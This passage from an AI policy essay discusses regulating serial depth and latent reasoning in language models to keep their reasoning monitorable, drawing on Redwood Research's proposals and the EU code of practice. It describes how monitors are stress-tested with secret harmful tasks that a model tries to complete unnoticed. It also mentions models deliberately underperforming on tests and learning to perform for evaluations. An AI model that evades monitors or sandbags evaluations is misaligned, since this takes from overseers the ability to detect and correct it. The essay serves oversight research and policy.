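An equivalent standard for AI might be the principle in O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. As a legal duty, this would leave companies unsure what they may build, because there is no agreement on how to measure scrutability or how large a loss is too much. AI developers also have nothing like the century of court decisions that competition lawyers can consult. A sensible compromise is to use a numerical measure to decide which models need attention, and a standard to decide what the company then has to show.

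### Eight requirements

A rule on depth should state its target, because people use "monitorability" to mean different things. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. By this definition, a model that hides its misbehaviour clumsily is more monitorable even if it is no more honest. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests in this way. A law meant to help investigators understand a model's motives after an incident would need a different target. A stated purpose also helps courts with cases nobody foresaw, although *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concedes there is little empirical evidence on how well such clauses work.

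Regulators also need evidence that hidden reasoning increases with depth across the range the rule covers. Astra's arithmetic horizon was seven times GPT-4's with at most twice the depth, so factors other than depth can matter more at ordinary depths. For latent-reasoning designs, the evidence comes only from small models. Comparing models trained on the same data, with and without extra depth, would help fill the gap. A cap on depth should wait for those results, but a disclosure rule could start without them and would help produce them.

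Two competent assessors should get the same figure for the same model, but the three counts of Gemma 3 1B ranged from 1,954 to 5,728. A rule could remove most of this variation by naming one method and publishing worked examples. Before adopting the method, the regulator could give several teams the same unfamiliar design and compare their answers. If the answers varied by 10% in either direction, a limit of 34,000 would in practice be a band from about 31,000 to 37,000, and a company whose model fell in that band would hire whichever team counted lowest.

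The rule must specify how much of the computation it covers and at what settings. Huginn's loop setting can change its depth thirteenfold, and the shared caches that Baert described can lengthen the hidden path with every token. The reported depth should therefore cover a whole answer, at the longest text and highest loop count the company allows, including any hidden states that agents pass to one another. A company that later raises either limit should have to report a new figure.

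Someone outside the company must be able to check the result. In the Volkswagen and German bank cases, researchers found the problem by making a comparison that the official checks left out. The equivalent for serial depth is to apply one counting method to several companies' models.

A second measure helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first, as the leverage ratio does for banks. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco use the Hubble Space Telescope as a warning. Its main mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns, but it passed its tests before launch because the test instruments were out of calibration and nobody made an effective independent check. The natural second measure for serial depth is a test of what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. Relabelling hidden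 steps as readable lowers only the depth figure, and deliberate underperformance by the model lowers only the test score.

The rule should also contain a clause against avoidance. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never "in orbit". The Soviets agreed to a better-worded ban only in 1979. NLS depth already has such a clause, which stops developers from modifying a model to treat its tokens as a different type of data. A legal version could disregard any change to a model that lowers the figure without shortening the hidden computation. Companies could still correct the figure by finding a shallower circuit for an unchanged model.

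Someone must also be responsible for revising the rule. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. By the end of 2000, it had raised the limit on six occasions, to about 436 times the original figure. Meanwhile, buyers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines could not work at any level. The government still kept that type of limit until 2006.

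Regular reviews might have ended the computer limit sooner, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Gasser and colleagues recommend a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a measure lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. Some companies would welcome that, so a law on serial depth should keep the duty to disclose in force during the review.

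Gasser and colleagues also object more generally to oversight by measurement. They argue that AI evaluations are part of the system they assess, because benchmark results feed back into training and a model can learn to perform for a test without being told to. They conclude that every metric will become less reliable over time, and that a better one only delays the problem. They want a body whose main job is to check whether measures still work. It would look for warning signs, such as leading models becoming hard to tell apart or scores improving without a matching improvement in real use.

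This criticism applies well to monitorability tests but less well to serial depth, which ordinary training does not change. The claim that all metrics decay is also too strong for measures under light pressure, such as the American census, which Campbell gives as an example. But warning signs would be useful for depth too, such as several companies reporting figures just under a limit.

Gasser and colleagues would rather regulate procedures than fixed outcomes. They cite American guidance on AI medical devices, which requires manufacturers to submit a plan in advance for modifying a device and validating each change. A developer whose model has an adjustable loop count could submit a similar plan for testing the model before raising the count.

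### What Redwood Research wants companies to report

Redwood Research's proposal of 10 September 2026 meets several of these requirements, although it is a request to companies, not a draft law. It covers general-purpose models at least as good as the best public models from six months earlier, but not specialised image generators. It also covers internal prototypes, partly because an unmonitorable design is easier to abandon early in development.

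Companies would mainly report the rough distribution of depths across these models. Ideally, they would give the greatest depth of any model in more than trivial use and the depth of the models their staff use most, each as a multiple of an open model's depth. Suppose a company's main models were all about as deep as Gemma 3 27B, but its researchers also regularly used a prototype 300 times as deep. These figures would reveal how much deeper the prototype was, which an average would obscure.

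Outside assessors could verify the figures through interviews and reports from employees, without seeing the architecture. Redwood doesn't list questions to ask, but an assessor could ask several engineers separately whether anything other than tokens passes from one forward pass to the next, how often each layer runs, and which passes share a cache. Inconsistent answers would justify a closer look.

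Redwood also proposes a measure that companies could use alongside depth or instead of it. A company would estimate how much a new architecture or training method improves performance, both without a chain of thought and overall. It would measure both gains with ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and compare the result with the historical trend.

Suppose that past models gained five points without a chain of thought for every ten points overall. If a new design adds four points overall, the trend predicts a gain of two without a chain of thought. A gain of eight would suggest that the design disproportionately helps hidden reasoning. But if better pre-training raised both scores at the usual ratio, the comparison would show nothing unusual, however capable of hidden reasoning the models became.

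Companies would also regularly share evidence about monitorability itself, for example every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. A new assessment might also follow when a new architecture or training method produces a model with significantly greater depth (Redwood does not define "significantly"), or when a company adopts a fundamentally new way of increasing depth.

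Redwood's sketch of these experiments includes stress tests that give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Testers try to get the model to complete the secret task without a monitor noticing. They start with a simple instruction, then optimise the prompt, then train the model to conceal what it is doing. Some training is necessary because the model might otherwise underperform on purpose. Researchers could also search real misbehaviour for the largest planning step that the model never wrote down. In a more ambitious test, auditors would investigate a model with a known hidden flaw and try to work out what it does, what motivates it and what training produced it.

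Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it thinks could reduce monitorability, what test results would show that such an architecture is acceptable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants outsiders to know roughly how much research computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to these architectures. This could provide a warning before there is a finished design whose depth anyone can calculate.

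### Trade secrets, cost and false reassurance

Companies will object that such reports reveal trade secrets. Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but considers the disclosure strongly in the public interest. Competitors would learn little about how a model works from a statement that it is 1.8 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B. If the figure jumped from 2 times to 2,000 times, they could infer that the company had probably made latent reasoning practical. That could be a very valuable secret, but it is also the change the public most needs to know about. A regulator could receive the figure immediately and publish it some months later, but outside researchers would then get less warning.

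Reporting depth is less of a burden than running the stress tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator takes seconds, and Redwood Research says consumer AI models can already calculate a reasonably good bound on depth if given its definition and the details of the architecture. Stress tests involve training models and hiring outside experts, so it makes sense to require depth figures from every covered developer and the fuller tests only for some models.

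The danger that depth reports will give false reassurance is harder to dismiss. Regular reports would encourage more statements like Pachocki's, which gave little indication of how much better Astra was at hidden reasoning. Redwood replies that depth complements tests of monitorability and hidden reasoning rather than replacing them. Politicians and journalists may still quote the depth figure alone, so a disclosure rule should require companies to publish the results of those tests beside it.

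### A trigger at a depth of 34,000

Suppose a regulator required further tests for any model with an NLS depth above 34,000. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000, so this leaves room for a doubling. At Redwood's estimated growth rate of 22% a year, a model at 17,000 would have successors at the trigger after

log 2 / log 1.22 ≈ 3.5 years

The rule would then start to apply to ordinary transformers. This could happen sooner, because some closed models may already be deeper. Successors to a model with a serial depth of 30,000 would reach the rule's threshold in under eight months.

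The trigger of 34,000 would easily catch latent reasoning. If one forward pass has a depth of 4,000 and the model takes 1,000 latent steps, the total depth is 4 million, about 118 times the trigger, so even a threefold counting error would make no difference. But the trigger would miss a model that runs all its layers twice if each run has a depth of 6,000, because the total would be only 12,000. Even five runs would total only 30,000.

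A trigger based on relative change would catch the looped model. The regulator could require tests whenever a model is more than 1.5 times as deep as the developer's deepest model from a year earlier.

| Change over one year | New depth | Above 34,000? | More than 1.5 times as deep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth from 17,000 | 20,740 | No | No |
| Ordinary growth from 30,870, three years later | 37,660 | Yes | No |
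| A 4,000-deep model starts taking 1,000 latent steps | 4 million | Yes | Yes |
| A 6,000-deep model starts running its layers twice | 12,000 | No | Yes |
| A 3,000-deep stack run twice replaces a 6,000-deep one | 6,000 | No | No |

As with the Gemma models, most counting errors cancel in a ratio. But a company could increase depth by 45% a year without ever triggering a test, and after four years its models would be 4.4 times as deep. To prevent this, the regulator could fix a starting point and raise it by only 22% a year. For a company starting at a depth of 6,000, the trigger in the third year would be 1.5 × 6,000 × 1.22³ ≈ 16,300. By then the company's model would have reached about 18,300, so it would need testing.

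A relative trigger treats developers unequally. A company that moved from 2,000 to 4,000 would face tests, while a competitor that stayed at 16,000 would not. Using both triggers would at least prevent any company from staying above 34,000 untested. Neither trigger would catch the last model in the table, which has the same depth as the model it replaces but could be deepened later by adding loops. Redwood's suggestion to assess each new technique would cover that case.

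### How to word a limit on latent reasoning

Some researchers want companies or governments to restrict latent reasoning, which they often call neuralese. They disagree about whether the restriction should refer to a model's design, its depth or its behaviour.

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a post from September 2026, favours a design rule that a model should not feed hidden states back through its layers. The post accepts that most technical experts prefer a threshold on serial steps, because a 128-layer model looped eight times is not inherently harder to monitor than a 1,024-layer model. But nobody has agreed on a threshold, and companies keep their layer counts secret, so outsiders can't show that anyone has crossed one. The post compares its rule to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even those weaker than the largest conventional bombs, because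 once countries accept small nuclear weapons there is no obvious place to stop.

A literal ban on recurrence would not track serial depth closely. It could cover Kimi K3, which carries a hidden summary from token to token but is only moderately deeper than an ordinary transformer. It would also prohibit running a 60-layer stack twice but allow 120 separate layers, which have the same serial depth.

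The post acknowledges that a law may need numbers for practical reasons, and compares such a law to anti-doping rules, which ban doping itself and use numerical limits to detect it. The cyclist Lance Armstrong boasted that he had never failed a test, but regulators caught him through his teammates' testimony. A rule on latent reasoning could work the same way, so a low depth figure would not protect a company whose engineers described a hidden channel between tokens.

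Choosing a limit on serial depth is difficult even for people who want one. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts Fabien Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations, which Geoffrey Irving would consider far too high. In the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one commenter suggests banning architectures with unbounded serial depth, which can be defined precisely in mathematical terms. Such a ban could apply to any design whose hidden path grows in proportion to the number of tokens or latent steps. It would cover COCONUT, full-bandwidth transformers and looped models with certain shared caches, but allow a fixed number of loops. This would avoid having to choose a number for serial depth, but it would need a separate limit on loops, since a fixed number can still be very large.

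*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* mainly proposes that companies agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers tried hard to help it succeed. This test would apply regardless of the model's architecture. The monitor could use whatever methods of reading hidden states the company uses in practice. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or reverse the change that had made the model harder to monitor.

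Another participant objects that a company would face this test after spending heavily on a model it wants to use. The result would depend on judgements such as how hard testers should push, and the company would have an incentive to make them in its own favour. Because retraining is so expensive, the company might instead fine-tune the model slightly to improve its score. The test also covers only the kinds of sabotage people already know to look for. One reply is that clear evidence of harm would make it easier to persuade a company to drop the design from its next model.

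That evidence could arrive too late, because a new architecture might make hidden reasoning grow faster across generations without making the first model noticeably better at it. Suppose the no-CoT time horizon starts at ten minutes, and each new generation doubles it for ordinary models but triples it for the new design. After one generation, the horizons are 20 and 30 minutes, a difference the available tests could barely detect. After three, they are 80 and 270 minutes, and by then the company may already depend on the new design.

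The same participant suggests combining a commitment on architecture with one on monitorability. This is the most convincing option, because people can apply an architectural rule before a company has invested in a model, while tests can find problems the rule missed. Companies could also promise to publish their monitorability results without having to reach a particular score, which would give them less reason to manipulate the tests.

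### What EU rules already ask for

Companies have already endorsed some of this reporting. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the position paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

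The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires a company to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report must describe the model's architecture in general terms and how it differs from those of the company's other models. It must also describe material changes that affect how companies assess and reduce risk. The chapter's examples of such changes include novel architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that is less legible to people.

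The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise, and can request a detailed description of the architecture. A company must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed. It must update a report sooner if a change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and the chapter's example is an increase in run-time compute. A company that raised its model's loop count might therefore have to report the increase. Independent evaluators must have access to the model's chains of thought, if there are any.

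The chapter does not mention serial depth or provide a way to calculate it. Because novel architectures and legibility appear only as examples, a company might describe a looped model as a more efficient transformer and leave out the number of loops. Companies are expected to interpret their commitments in light of the chapter's purpose, so the omission would be hard to defend, but the AI Office would have to notice it. A prototype that never reaches the market needs no Model Report of its own, although reports on other models must outline the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months. The public sees at most a summary without sensitive commercial information.

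The AI Office could close much of this gap through guidance, which the experts who led drafting of the chapter have urged it to issue as technology develops. In that guidance, the Office could ask companies for a depth figure, the counting method, the maximum loop count and a description of any hidden states that pass between tokens or agents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models from any provider the Act covers, including companies that have not signed the code.
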